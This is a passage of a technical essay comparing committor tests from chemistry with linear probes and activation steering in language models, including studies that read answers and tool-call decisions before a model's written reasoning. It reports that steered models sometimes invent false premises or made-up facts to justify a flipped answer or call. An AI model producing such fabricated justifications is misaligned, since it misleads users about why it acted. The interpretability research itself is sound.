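The researchers tried two coordinates with that property. The first measured progress along a straight line from one cage to the other, and the second along a curve. Neither a committor histogram at the middle nor the peak of p(TP|q) could have distinguished them. But free-energy calculations along the straight coordinate showed *hysteresis*, meaning that the result depended on the system's history, while those along the curved coordinate converged without it.

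The straight coordinate fails on either side of the middle because it does not follow the direction in which the pathway leaves the intermediate. The methane could therefore advance to higher values of that coordinate without taking the route into the next cage. The curved coordinate follows the pathway both early, where the committor is about 0.3, and late, where it is about 0.7. Hysteresis is indirect evidence of a bad level set. The direct test would be a committor histogram at each of those two stages, where the straight coordinate should give a wider distribution than the curved one.

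A chemist who wants a measure of progress, not just a dividing line, therefore has to test several level sets. The noise correction makes this practical. Five level sets with 100 states each and 10 runs per state take 5,000 trajectories, half the number the original procedure would need for one level set with 100 states.

The standard of 0.15 does not apply to these other level sets, because Peters chose it for a mean of 1/2. The largest possible σ for a given mean μ is √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 at a mean of 1/2 but only 0.3 at the early stage where the mean committor is 0.1, so a σ of 0.15 there is already half the maximum. One fairer comparison is σ²/[μ(1 − μ)], which runs from 0 for a perfect level set to 1 for a complete split, whatever the mean. On this scale, a σ of 0.15 gives 0.09 where the mean is 1/2 and 0.25 where it is 0.1.

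## Learning coordinates from trajectory outcomes, 2005 to 2026

A committor histogram shows whether a proposed coordinate works, but it gives little help in finding a better one. Each new candidate has its own level sets, so a chemist has to collect new states and launch new trajectories to test it. From 2005 onwards, chemists increasingly collected states and outcomes first, then used a computer to find the combination of variables that best predicted the outcomes.

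Ma and Dinner, whose search found the missing torque in the dipeptide in water, trained a neural network to predict committors they had already estimated. A *genetic algorithm* chose the network's inputs by scoring many combinations of variables on how well they predicted the committors, keeping the best, and mixing and altering those to make the next round. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) lists the candidate variables, which included distances between atoms, bond angles, twist angles, the density of the water at points around the molecule, and the forces and torques the water exerts. The search could find the torque only because Ma and Dinner had included torques among the candidates.

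### Fitting a coordinate to single outcomes

Ma and Dinner's method required a committor estimate for every training state, which took a lot of computation. A year later, Peters and Trout removed that requirement by fitting the coordinate directly to the outcomes of individual trajectories.

Their sampling procedure, *aimless shooting*, is a version of transition path sampling. The computer picks one of three closely spaced points on the current trajectory, draws entirely new velocities, and runs the system forwards and backwards in time. If the new trajectory connects the basins, it supplies the next three points. A launch from far down either slope almost never connects the basins, so the launch points stay near the boundary even though nobody knows beforehand where it is. In Peters and Trout's examples, about a quarter of launches connected the two basins. The other launches are just as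 useful for the fit, which uses the outcome of every launch.

The model for the committor is

p_B = [1 + tanh(r)]/2, with r = α₁q₁ + … + α_m q_m − α₀,

where q₁ to q_m are candidate variables and the α's are adjustable weights. The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcomes. A launch that ended in B contributes a factor p_B, and one that ended in A contributes 1 − p_B. The computer looks for the weights that make the product as large as possible. When the dynamics are diffusive, each launch counts twice, once for each direction in time.

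Adding a variable never lowers the best likelihood, so the fit needs a rule for when to stop. Peters and Trout used the *Bayesian information criterion*, adding another variable only if it raised the log-likelihood by at least ½ ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. They tried it on clusters in the Ising model, on two- and three-dimensional lattices. "Surface" in this table means the perimeter of a two-dimensional cluster and the surface area of a three-dimensional one.

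| Variables in r | Log-likelihood, two dimensions | Log-likelihood, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Surface only | −6723.8 | −7400.2 |
| Size only | −6273.5 | −6656.9 |
| Size and surface | −6268.5 | −6596.5 |
| Gain from adding surface to size | 5.0 | 60.4 |
| Gain required | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Including surface is clearly justified in three dimensions but only barely in two. Among clusters of the same size, those with more surface are less likely to grow in three dimensions but more likely to grow in two, where surface means perimeter. Peters and Trout explain the difference by the fate of a single spin that sticks out from a smooth side, which tends to start a new layer in two dimensions and to disappear in three.

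Passing the criterion means the data support an effect, but the effect may be small. Doubling the number of launches roughly doubles the gain from a useful variable but raises the required gain by only 0.35. With enough launches, even a variable of no practical importance will pass.

The whole fit took about a tenth as much computation as one committor histogram. A chemist who later thinks of another variable can compute it at the saved launch points and refit without running new trajectories.

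### The same equation as a linear probe

The function that Peters and Trout fitted can be rewritten as

[1 + tanh(r)]/2 = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, so maximizing the likelihood with a linear r is logistic regression with weights 2α. If the candidate variables are the components of an activation vector h, the result is a logistic linear probe. In recent chemistry work, Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026) explicitly write the committor as 1/(1 + e^(−q)), where a neural network computes q, in *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*.

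A probe for tool calls is usually trained on prompts with one recorded action each, and the prompts are not selected for being ones where the model could go either way. Aimless shooting concentrates on states from which both outcomes are still possible, and draws new randomness for every launch. Because of this difference in training data, the accuracy of two probes with the same equation can be evidence for different things.

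Even with the right training data, a model that fits well can give a poor coordinate. If the candidate variables leave out the one that decides the outcome, the fitted curve can match the outcome totals on a level set that mixes states already settled on different outcomes, as in the ten-state case. The Bayesian information criterion will not detect this mixture, because it only compares models built from the candidate variables.

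Peters and Trout therefore recommend finishing with a committor histogram. If it is centred on 1/2 but too broad, the list needs more variables. If it has an extra peak near 0 or 1, the fitted level set may extend beyond the transition pathway, where all the launch points lie, and cut through a low-energy region that the fit did not cover. Adding states from that region to the data and refitting with a curved boundary can correct this.

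### Neural networks and their explanations

Replacing a linear r with a neural network lets r represent a curved boundary, or a variable whose effect depends on another variable, and the rest of the method stays the same. Mori and colleagues train their networks on committor estimates instead of single outcomes. They minimise the *cross-entropy*, which extends the same likelihood from outcomes of 0 or 1 to fractions in between.

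For alanine dipeptide in vacuum, they launched 100 runs from each of 2,000 configurations near the expected transition state. The network's inputs were the sines and cosines of 45 twist angles. To check the result, they selected from 800 held-out configurations those with q between −0.2 and 0.2, for which the predicted committor is between 0.40 and 0.60. The estimated committors of these configurations had a clear peak at 1/2. The same was true of configurations selected by a linear model with the same inputs, so this transition did not need a deep network. However, the test and training configurations came from the same sampling, so the check could not reveal a level set that leaves the pathway.

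A network with 90 inputs does not show which of them matter, so Mori and colleagues used two explanation methods. *LIME* makes small changes to one state and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the network's output. *SHAP* divides each prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both methods attributed most of the prediction to φ and θ, the two angles that Bolhuis and colleagues had found by hand. φ contributed most near either basin, and θ contributed most near the transition state. A single linear model fitted to all the states could not have shown this change, because its weights are the same everywhere.

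Ten networks with different numbers of layers and nodes produced nearly identical coordinates and ranked the inputs similarly by importance. For the dipeptide in water, the important inputs included the electrical potential that the water creates at one hydrogen atom. Mori and colleagues note that this resembles Ma and Dinner's torque, although the two studies examined different changes of shape.

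The method worked less well for sodium chloride in water. Mori and colleagues gave the network 1,296 variables describing how water surrounds the ions, and launched 100 runs from each of 7,600 configurations. The committors of the test configurations followed the expected S-shaped curve when plotted against q, but near q = 0 they were spread widely between 0 and 1, with no sharp peak at 1/2. The researchers suspect that the large number of inputs caused this spread, and also suggest that the variables may not fully capture how the water rearranges.

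SHAP still ranked the oxygen atoms around the sodium ion highest for this network. That ranking explains only the network's output, which was not a good coordinate, so the evidence that the top inputs matter comes from two other results. In plots of each of the two highest-ranked inputs against the distance between the ions, a clear line separated configurations heading for A from those heading for B. Both inputs also correlate with the water variables that Mullen and colleagues had identified earlier.

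Negedly and colleagues use the learned committor to decide where to launch trajectories next. A second network generates new configurations near the predicted boundary. They launch two trajectories from each and use the outcomes to improve the committor model for the next round. Estimating σ takes at least two launches per state, so the same data could in principle support a test of the committor distribution, if the chemist weights the states by how often they occur at equilibrium. The published tests of the method cover a two-dimensional toy landscape and a model polymer.

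A small average error on held-out states is weak evidence for any of these models. Banushkina and Krivov (2025), in *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics*, give an example in which the folded state of a protein is 1,000 times as common as the transition state. If a model mistakes 1% of folded configurations for transition states, it is still about 99% accurate overall, but ten of every eleven configurations it places at the transition are really folded.

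### Checks that need fewer launches, or none

Brute-force committor estimates are sometimes impractical or impossible. Some crystal trajectories take too long to simulate, and patients in medical records cannot be restarted from a chosen state. Chodera and Pande's check compares observed splitting frequencies with those predicted from the free-energy profile. It uses a long equilibrium recording that reaches both ends many times, so it needs no new trajectories, but it assumes diffusive motion along the coordinate. It can show that a profile does not match the motion, but because it compares averages, it can miss a mixture of states already committed to one end or the other.

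The prediction also depends on D(q), the rate of random motion at each value of the coordinate. In the general formula, p_B(q) is proportional to the integral of exp(F/k_BT)/D from A's edge up to q. Some choice of D exactly reproduces any smooth observed curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Adjusting D until the curves agree therefore doesn't test the coordinate, so D has to be measured separately, for example from how quickly short stretches of trajectory spread out.

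Researchers often use a looser version of the comparison with fitted models. They group states by predicted committor and count how many in each group go on to reach B. Banushkina and Krivov warn that agreement only shows that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities are right on average. Rescaling a poor coordinate to match the observed frequencies also gives perfect agreement.

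Peters, Bolhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Reaction coordinates, one-dimensional Smoluchowski equations, and a test for dynamical self-consistency*, proposed a check that uses trajectories much shorter than a full transition. They launched a swarm of these trajectories from each of many states and recorded how q had changed by the end. If q contains all the relevant information, swarms from different states with the same q should drift and spread in the same way. They measured how far each swarm differed from the pooled swarms at that value of q, then averaged over the states. They used 1,000 trajectories per swarm and got similar results with 100.

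The same swarms can test any number of coordinates. Because the check compares individual states, it can detect a missing variable that changes how q moves. Researchers need a starting coordinate with a barrier between the basins to choose where to launch the swarms, but that coordinate can be poor. On a landscape with a narrow pass, Peters and colleagues recovered nearly the right direction even when their starting coordinate was almost at right angles to it.

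However, the method works only when motion along the true coordinate is diffusive and follows a single channel, which rules out ion pairs in water and much of protein folding. It also fails when the barrier is a broad, sharp ridge, unless the starting coordinate is already nearly right. A useless coordinate can also pass. In one example from Peters and colleagues, the basins lie at x = −1 and x = 1, while y relaxes towards zero in the same way everywhere. The value of y predicts its own future perfectly but contains no information about which basin comes next. Checking first that the coordinate separates A from B removes this case, but less obvious ones may survive, so they still recommend a final committor analysis.

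Krivov's criterion relies on a property of the committor itself. If a state has a committor of 0.3, the average committor of the states that follow it, at any later time, is also 0.3. Trajectories that have already reached a basin keep the value 0 or 1. For a true committor q, therefore,

⟨q(t + Δt) − q(t)⟩ = 0

for all moments at which q(t) has a given value, and for every time lag Δt. The criterion, Z_q, adds up these average changes along the coordinate. If the coordinate is the committor, a plot of Z_q against q is flat at every lag, apart from statistical noise.

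This check needs only recorded trajectories, which do not have to reach either basin. Banushkina and Krivov cut a long protein simulation into about 300,000 fragments averaging five steps each and deleted some of the values. Most fragments never reached either basin, so predicted and observed committors disagreed even for a good coordinate, but Z_q remained roughly flat.

The criterion can also detect overfitting. In one run on the original simulation, the objective function kept falling, but after about 20,000 rounds Z_q became less flat because the fit had begun to match chance features of the few recorded transitions.

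At any single lag, Z_q still averages over states with the same coordinate value, so a rise from some states can cancel a fall from others. Comparing lags helps with equilibrium data, because Z_q should have the same height at every lag for a true committor, and a missing variable usually makes it fall as the lag grows. With other data, the height may change with the lag even for a true committor, so a fall no longer indicates a missing variable. Precision depends on the number of transitions, and the 146 in the protein simulation limit it to roughly 10%.

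The 2025 extension compensates for missing variables by using values from earlier frames. If the data leave out how the water is arranged, the protein's recent movements may still reflect it. Banushkina and Krivov could not reach the committor using only angles along the protein's backbone, even after a million rounds of optimisation. When they added values from up to ten earlier frames, the coordinate passed the Z_q check after 100,000 rounds. Earlier positions can also substitute for velocity in systems whose committor depends on momentum.

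A coordinate built this way is a list of values for the recorded frames, with no formula for computing its value for a new state. Two identical configurations can have different values if trajectories reached them by different routes. A chemist therefore cannot collect new configurations at one value of the coordinate and run a committor histogram on them unless each configuration comes with the trajectory that led to it.

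## Probes and steering directions as evidence for a coordinate

Two studies from 2026 use a pair of experiments as evidence for a direction in a language model's activations. In the first experiment, a linear probe predicts the model's behaviour from its activations, and in the second, the researchers push the activations along a direction and count how often the behaviour changes. Both studies use the model's own behaviour as the label. This avoids the problem with the Tamil-first model, whose probe predicted whether a prompt needed a tool rather than whether the model would call one.

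### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its activations before this reasoning begins. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable.

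Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. The model then wrote its reasoning and answer at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers used the answer as the label. They averaged the activations for "yes" and for "no" over 500 training questions per task, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activation and this direction.

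The reported *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the scores separate the two groups completely. On 500 held-out questions per task, the AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and 0.993 for social judgements in every model. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. A lower AUC before the written reasoning is to be expected for deduction, because reasoning helps most on that task. It raised the accuracy of the largest Gemma model from 65% to 90%.

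When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 52 to 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, even though the probe is almost perfect on that task. The two results are compatible. A prompt can have a committor close to 0 or 1 because the model hardly ever writes such reasoning itself, and still lead to the other answer when someone inserts that reasoning.

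The steering experiment added the direction to the activations at every token after the prompt, on questions that the model had answered correctly. This flipped more than half of the answers. As a control, random directions of the same length, at right angles to the proposed one, were added instead. These also flipped answers, but their flip rate levelled off near 50%, as expected if the model is so disrupted that it can only guess. A flip rate of 50% is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the proposed direction has to be compared with the random ones. It flipped more answers than they did in every case, and the difference was largest in the two largest models.

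Cox and colleagues also looked at what the steered models wrote. Some invented a false premise and then argued correctly from it to the new answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the ability to reason was intact. The support for this is mixed. A language model sorted a random sample of 200 steered responses that ended in a wrong answer. It classed 47 as reasoning correctly from false premises, but 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

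### Tool calls that a probe can read before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probe gave the "Baby Shark" prompt a 0.16 probability of a tool call, studied two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They took prompts from two collections of tool-use problems, When2Call and BFCL, and labelled each prompt by whether the model called a tool. A logistic probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

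To steer, they subtracted the average activation of prompts without a call from that of prompts with one, and added or subtracted the result before and during generation. They tried each direction of push on 100 held-out prompts per model and collection, and give the overall range of flips as 7 to 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

| Model and collection | Calls that steering suppressed | Calls that steering induced |
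|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Their control was a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, which separates true from false statements in logic puzzles. Steering with it flipped no decisions, which makes it a cleaner control than the random directions of Cox and colleagues and is evidence against the idea that any large enough disturbance changes the behaviour. When steering did induce a call, the written reasoning usually contained excuses for it. Two judging models agreed on 58 of the induced calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and found invented facts or intentions in 53 of them.

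Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that these models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate in text. Cox and colleagues are a little more cautious. They say that a representation of the coming answer must both predict and influence that answer, and that their directions do both, but that these conditions are necessary and "not sufficient". They suspect that the directions represent general concepts such as "implausible", which lead to the answer in the context of a particular question.

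### Detectors and coordinates

This evidence is enough for many purposes. A *detector* is a score used to predict the outcome, and it only has to be accurate on the cases where it will be used. Suppose an engineer wants to load a search tool in advance whenever a call is likely. Loading it needlessly wastes one second, and failing to load it loses four. If the engineer knows only a prompt's score, the best rule is to load the tool whenever more than a fifth of the prompts with that score lead to a call. The average time lost is the same whether each prompt with a given score has a one-in-five chance of leading to a call, or a fifth of them always lead to a call and the rest never do.

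A coordinate has to satisfy a stricter condition, which is that its score gives the right probability for each prompt, not just the right average over prompts with the same score. People often rely on this condition without noticing. For example, Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest training a model with a penalty on high probe confidence before the reasoning begins, in the hope that the reasoning would then do more to determine the action. This treats a prompt's score as a measure of how settled the action already is. If half the prompts with a score of 0.5 always lead to a call and the other half never do, the penalty would not apply to these prompts even though their outcomes are already settled.

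### A 99.8% accurate probe with a flat histogram

A simple model shows how far accuracy and the committor distribution can come apart. Let the committor be

p_B = Φ(q + ch),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, q is the probe score, and h is a missing variable that follows a standard normal distribution independently of q. In the tool-call case, h could be how insistently the user words the request. The number c sets how much h matters. At q = 0 this is the mountain pass again, with c in the place of τ/ℓ.

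The average committor at a given score is easy to find. An outcome with probability Φ(q + ch) is the same as the event that q + ch exceeds a random number z with a standard normal distribution. Since z − ch is normal with variance 1 + c², the average over h is

μ(q) = Φ(q/√(1 + c²)).

Suppose c = 1 and we test the probe on clear cases, half at q = 4 and half at q = −4. It predicts B for positive scores and A for negative ones, and is right with probability Φ(4/√2), or 99.8%. At q = 0 the committor is Φ(h), which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

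The missing variable has the same weight at q = 4 as at q = 0, but at q = 4 it rarely changes which outcome is likelier. A is likelier only when h is below −4, which happens about three times in 100,000. A test set of clear cases therefore doesn't reveal the missing variable. Accuracy on borderline cases doesn't reveal it either, because at q = 0 the probe is right half the time whatever c is, and a perfect coordinate would do no better.

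At q = 0 the variance of the committors is σ² = arcsin(c²/(1 + c²))/2π, which gives these values:

| c | σ at q = 0 | Committors at q = 0 | Probe is 99.8% accurate on prompts at | AUC is 0.95 if the scores have a standard deviation of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all equal to 1/2 | q = ±2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | one peak at 1/2 | q = ±3.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.29 | flat | q = ±4.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | peaks near 0 and 1 | q = ±8.9 | 7.3 |

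The last column assumes that the scores in the test set follow a normal distribution around zero. With c = 0.3 the coordinate meets Peters's standard of 0.15, and with c = 3 it is close to a complete split, but all four rows can have the same accuracy and AUC. The wider spread of scores in the lower rows can't be used to tell the rows apart, because the units of a probe score are arbitrary. Dividing each score by √(1 + c²) makes the four sets of scores and outcomes statistically identical, so no analysis of the scores and outcomes alone could recover c.

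The difference can appear when the probe is applied to a new population. Suppose that c = 1 and every prompt in the new setting has h = 1. At q = 0, 84% of continuations now reach B instead of half, so the old boundary is wrong. On prompts at q = ±4, the probe is still more than 99.9% accurate. If the score were a true coordinate, a change in h would have no effect.

### Why calibration does not help

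Requiring a probe to be calibrated as well as accurate fixes the mean of the committor distribution at each score, but not its width. Converting each score q in the example to Φ(q/√(1 + c²)), the kind of rescaling that Banushkina and Krivov warn about, makes the probe perfectly calibrated. With c = 1, the prompts at q = 1 get a probability of 0.76, and 76% of their outcomes are B. But 39% of these prompts have a committor above 0.9, and for 16% of them A is the more likely outcome.

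Statisticians know this problem well. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a probability of 0.6. Everyone in one part of the group could have cancer, while only 20% of another part do. The paper also gives an example of a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, although every probability it outputs is wrong. This only requires that the true probability always lies on the same side of the decision threshold as the score.

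The resulting error is called *grouping loss*, because the score groups cases with different true probabilities. For the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the grouping loss at a single score is σ², the variance of the committors at that score. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) gives an example much like the one above, in which a score computed from one of two relevant components is perfectly calibrated given that component but still has a grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to the confidence that language models attach to their answers, where errors can also cancel out and leave a calibration error of zero.

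### What one outcome per state can reveal

Let Y be the recorded outcome, 1 for B and 0 for A. Since Y² = Y, its variance among the states with score q is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). In the noise correction, the average of p_B(1 − p_B) over the same states was μ(1 − μ) − σ². Since σ² is the variance of p_B, it follows that

Var(Y|q) = E[p_B(1 − p_B)|q] + Var(p_B|q).

The average of p_B(1 − p_B) on the right-hand side is the part due to chance, which would remain even if every detail of the state were known. Var(p_B|q), or σ², is the part due to missing variables. A data set with one outcome per state determines only the left-hand side, μ(1 − μ), and not how it divides into these two parts. At q = 0 the total is 0.25 in every row of the table above. With c = 0, all of it is due to chance. With c = 1, 0.167 is due to chance and 0.083 to missing variables, and with c = 3, the parts are 0.072 and 0.178.

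Sampling a second outcome from each state can show whether every state could go either way or the set mixes states already committed to opposite outcomes, as Peters's correction for sampling noise already implied. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. It takes a second independent doctor's opinion on each scan to tell whether every scan is ambiguous or half the patients plainly need a cast and the other half plainly do not.

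Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, prove a general version. With two outcomes, the probability of getting B twice from the same state, averaged over the group, exceeds μ² by exactly σ². A model that correctly predicts pairs of outcomes therefore also gives the right spread of true probabilities among the cases it cannot tell apart. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, happen only once. But anyone with access to a language model can run the same prompt again, and researchers can train probes on the resampled outcomes.

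The two studies of 2026 give each prompt a single label, so their AUCs give no information about σ. Another figure from Esakkiraja and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They trained a separate probe on activations from the end of the reasoning, where it predicts the action almost perfectly. It agreed with the probe from before the reasoning on more than 80% of prompts. The disagreements, which could be nearly a fifth of all prompts, might come from prompts on which the model could have taken either action, or equally from prompts whose action was settled from the start by something that the early probe missed.

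The control experiment, which used an unrelated direction, may indicate how the prompts' committors were distributed. If its runs drew fresh random tokens, each was in effect a second run of its prompt, and every second run ended the same way as the first. Almost all the prompts must then have had committors very close to 0 or 1, so the experiment included few prompts from which both actions were likely, and those matter most for a coordinate. If the runs instead repeated the same random choices, the control provides no information about committors.

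Single outcomes can still help test a coordinate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a level set by some other recorded property and compare how often each part reaches B. In their illustration, a group with a score of 0.7 divides into regions where the true rates are 0.6 and 0.8. If the regions are equally large, σ is at least 0.1. Using this kind of estimate, they found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. A researcher could do the same with tool-call prompts, for instance by splitting those with a middling score by topic or by the number of tools available.

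When the group covers a range of scores, pooling them makes σ look larger than it is, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract a correction. The method also gives only a lower bound. A clear difference between the parts refutes the coordinate, but finding no difference may just mean that nobody recorded the property that matters.

### Three degrees away from a good coordinate

The probit example assumes a missing variable of whatever strength is needed. In a simulation, a tiny error in the coordinate's direction is enough to create such a variable. In *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting*, rotating a good coordinate by 3 degrees changed the histogram from a single peak at 0.5 to peaks near 0 and 1. The shape of the landscape explains why such a small rotation had such a large effect.

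The landscape has two wells, at x = −3 and x = 3 ångström. It is stretched tenfold in the y direction, so each well is a trough more than 100 ångström long and only a few wide. A ridge 12 k_BT high separates them, except at a narrow gap near y = 0, where the height is only 3 k_BT. The tilted coordinate is zero along the line x = −0.052y. This line passes through the gap, but 57 ångström away in either direction it reaches the bottom of a trough, at x = ±3. By the published energy formula, the energy there is only about 0.4 k_BT, far lower than in the gap. Most of the states on the line are therefore settled.

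The tilted coordinate detects which trough a state is in almost as well as the good one does. Calculated from the same formula, it puts about 95% of equilibrium states on the correct side of zero, with an AUC of about 0.99. Nearly all of those states lie inside one trough or the other, so a test on them shows little beyond whether the coordinate can tell the troughs apart. Benchmark prompts may be similar, if most of them clearly do or clearly do not call for a tool.

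The missing variable here is y. Because the landscape is symmetric, y alone does not help predict which trough the particle will reach. It helps only among states that share a value of the tilted coordinate, so a researcher who screened variables one at a time for a correlation with the outcome would discard it.

### What a steering flip adds

A probe may detect a by-product of whatever determines the behaviour, and a by-product can predict the behaviour perfectly without influencing it. Steering tests whether there is an influence. Cox and colleagues may have found such a by-product in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. On the anachronism questions its probe had an AUC above 0.9, yet steering along the probe's direction changed hardly more answers than steering in a random direction. They think the final answer in such models may depend more on the written reasoning, though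 they allow that their steering method may not suit these models. In the other models steering did flip answers, which is evidence that the direction, or something that changes with it, affects the outcome.

Results from chemistry give a reason to consider the size of the effect too. On the landscape with the two troughs, the simulators also used *metadynamics*, which pushes a system away from places it has already visited along a chosen coordinate. Pushing along x made the particle cross about 200 times sooner, while pushing along a coordinate rotated by 24 degrees gave almost no speedup. The effect of a push therefore depends on how good the coordinate is, but it is a coarse measure and is most informative when comparing several directions on the same system.

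A high flip rate does not rule out a large missing variable. In the probit model, steering adds a to the score, so the committor becomes Φ(q + a + ch). If prompts start at q = −4 and c = 1, adding 8 sends 99.8% of continuations to B, although the histogram at q = 0 is as flat as before. If c = 3, adding 8 sends 90% to B, and adding 13 sends 99.8%. The flip rate depends only on where the prompts end up, and a strong push moves them past the region where the missing variable decides the outcome.

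A steering vector computed as the difference between two averages includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of prompts. If prompts that lead to a call tend to be more insistently worded as well as better matched to a tool, adding the vector changes both properties at once. A flip is then evidence that the two properties together affect the behaviour, while the probe score might measure only one of them. In the tool-call study, Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted with logistic regression weights and steered with the difference of averages, so the two experiments used different vectors. Cox and colleagues used one vector for both.

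Both studies also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its response. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from the vector directly favouring one answer as the model writes it, without changing anything that was present before the reasoning. They suggest testing this by no longer adding the vector before the model reaches its final answer.

The flip rates for GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call are a reason for caution about the tool-call direction. As Esakkiraja and colleagues tripled the strength of the push, the share of calls it suppressed barely changed (10%, 9%, then 11%), while the share it induced rose from 3% to 13% to 21%. If the score alone determined whether the model makes a call, a stronger push against calls should prevent more of them. Perhaps the prompts with calls started much further from the boundary than those without, something outside the direction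 sustains the call, or the model recovers from the push later. The flip rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

In one successful flip, a user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.9992. Without steering, the model calls the search function. With steering, it writes at length about whether the city's name needs a state after it, then asks the user for more details. The experiment compares this prompt with and without steering, at very different scores. A committor test would compare it with other prompts that score 0.9992, and would continue each many times without steering.

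## Resampling language models from a shared prefix, 2024 to 2026

Several research groups use resampling, mostly to find out where in a response the answer becomes settled. The frequencies they record are committor estimates if B is one particular answer, A is every other ending, and the prefix fixes everything except the random draws. The groups use other names for the committor, such as "outcome distribution" or "behaviour probability".

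### One token at a time

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the final answer. Their method, *Forking Paths Analysis*, starts from one response that GPT-3.5 generated by always picking the most likely token. At each position, they took up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next, appended each to the prefix, and sampled 30 continuations. A second language model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They then averaged the answer distributions across the alternative tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get the outcome distribution of the prefix.

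The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used about a million tokens per response. One question depended on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until the response named Mia Sara, after which almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a school maths problem, the likely answer changed depending on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by". A statistical model for detecting sudden changes found at least one in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, in 43% of responses to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in none of the responses to puzzles about coin flips.

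Such jumps must balance, because the committor of a prefix is the average of the committors after each possible next token, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose a prefix has a committor of 0.3, and one token, with a 25% chance of coming next, raises it to 0.9. The other tokens must then lower it to 0.1 on average.

Reusing these outcome distributions as committors requires checking how they were weighted. The published formula weights each continuation by its probability. This is correct for a sum over all possible continuations, but sampling already produces likelier continuations more often, so an estimate from samples has to weight every sample equally. The 5% cutoff also leaves out unlikely next tokens, which matters if one of them leads to the behaviour of interest.

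In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement from one position to the next is noise. They ran two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions, sampling 200 continuations for each likely next token, and 1,000 on two of the questions. As they added continuations, most of the jitter disappeared, leaving long flat or slowly drifting stretches separated by a few sharp changes. The distance between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations.

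That is how independent sampling should behave, and with two outcomes the noise is binomial, as Peters's correction requires. But the correction applies only if the first token is drawn at random along with the rest. Forking Paths Analysis samples a fixed number of continuations from each likely first token. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and one always leads to A and the other always to B. The committor is 1/2, and this design estimates it as exactly 1/2 every time, so subtracting binomial noise would make σ too small. Bigelow and colleagues note that choosing a branch at random for each continuation restores the counts expected from independent sampling.

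They also reduced the number of continuations needed by pooling those from neighbouring positions wherever they detected no sharp change. With measurements at every fourth token, pooled estimates from 5 continuations per branch were about as accurate as unpooled estimates from 25, and pooled estimates from 30 were about as accurate as unpooled estimates from 100. But pooled estimates suit a committor histogram poorly, because they blend the committors of different prefixes and their errors are no longer independent. They were also slightly less accurate than unpooled estimates near the largest jumps, and their 90% intervals covered the observed values only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method.

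### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models write much longer responses, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled at the start of each sentence. They chose ten maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

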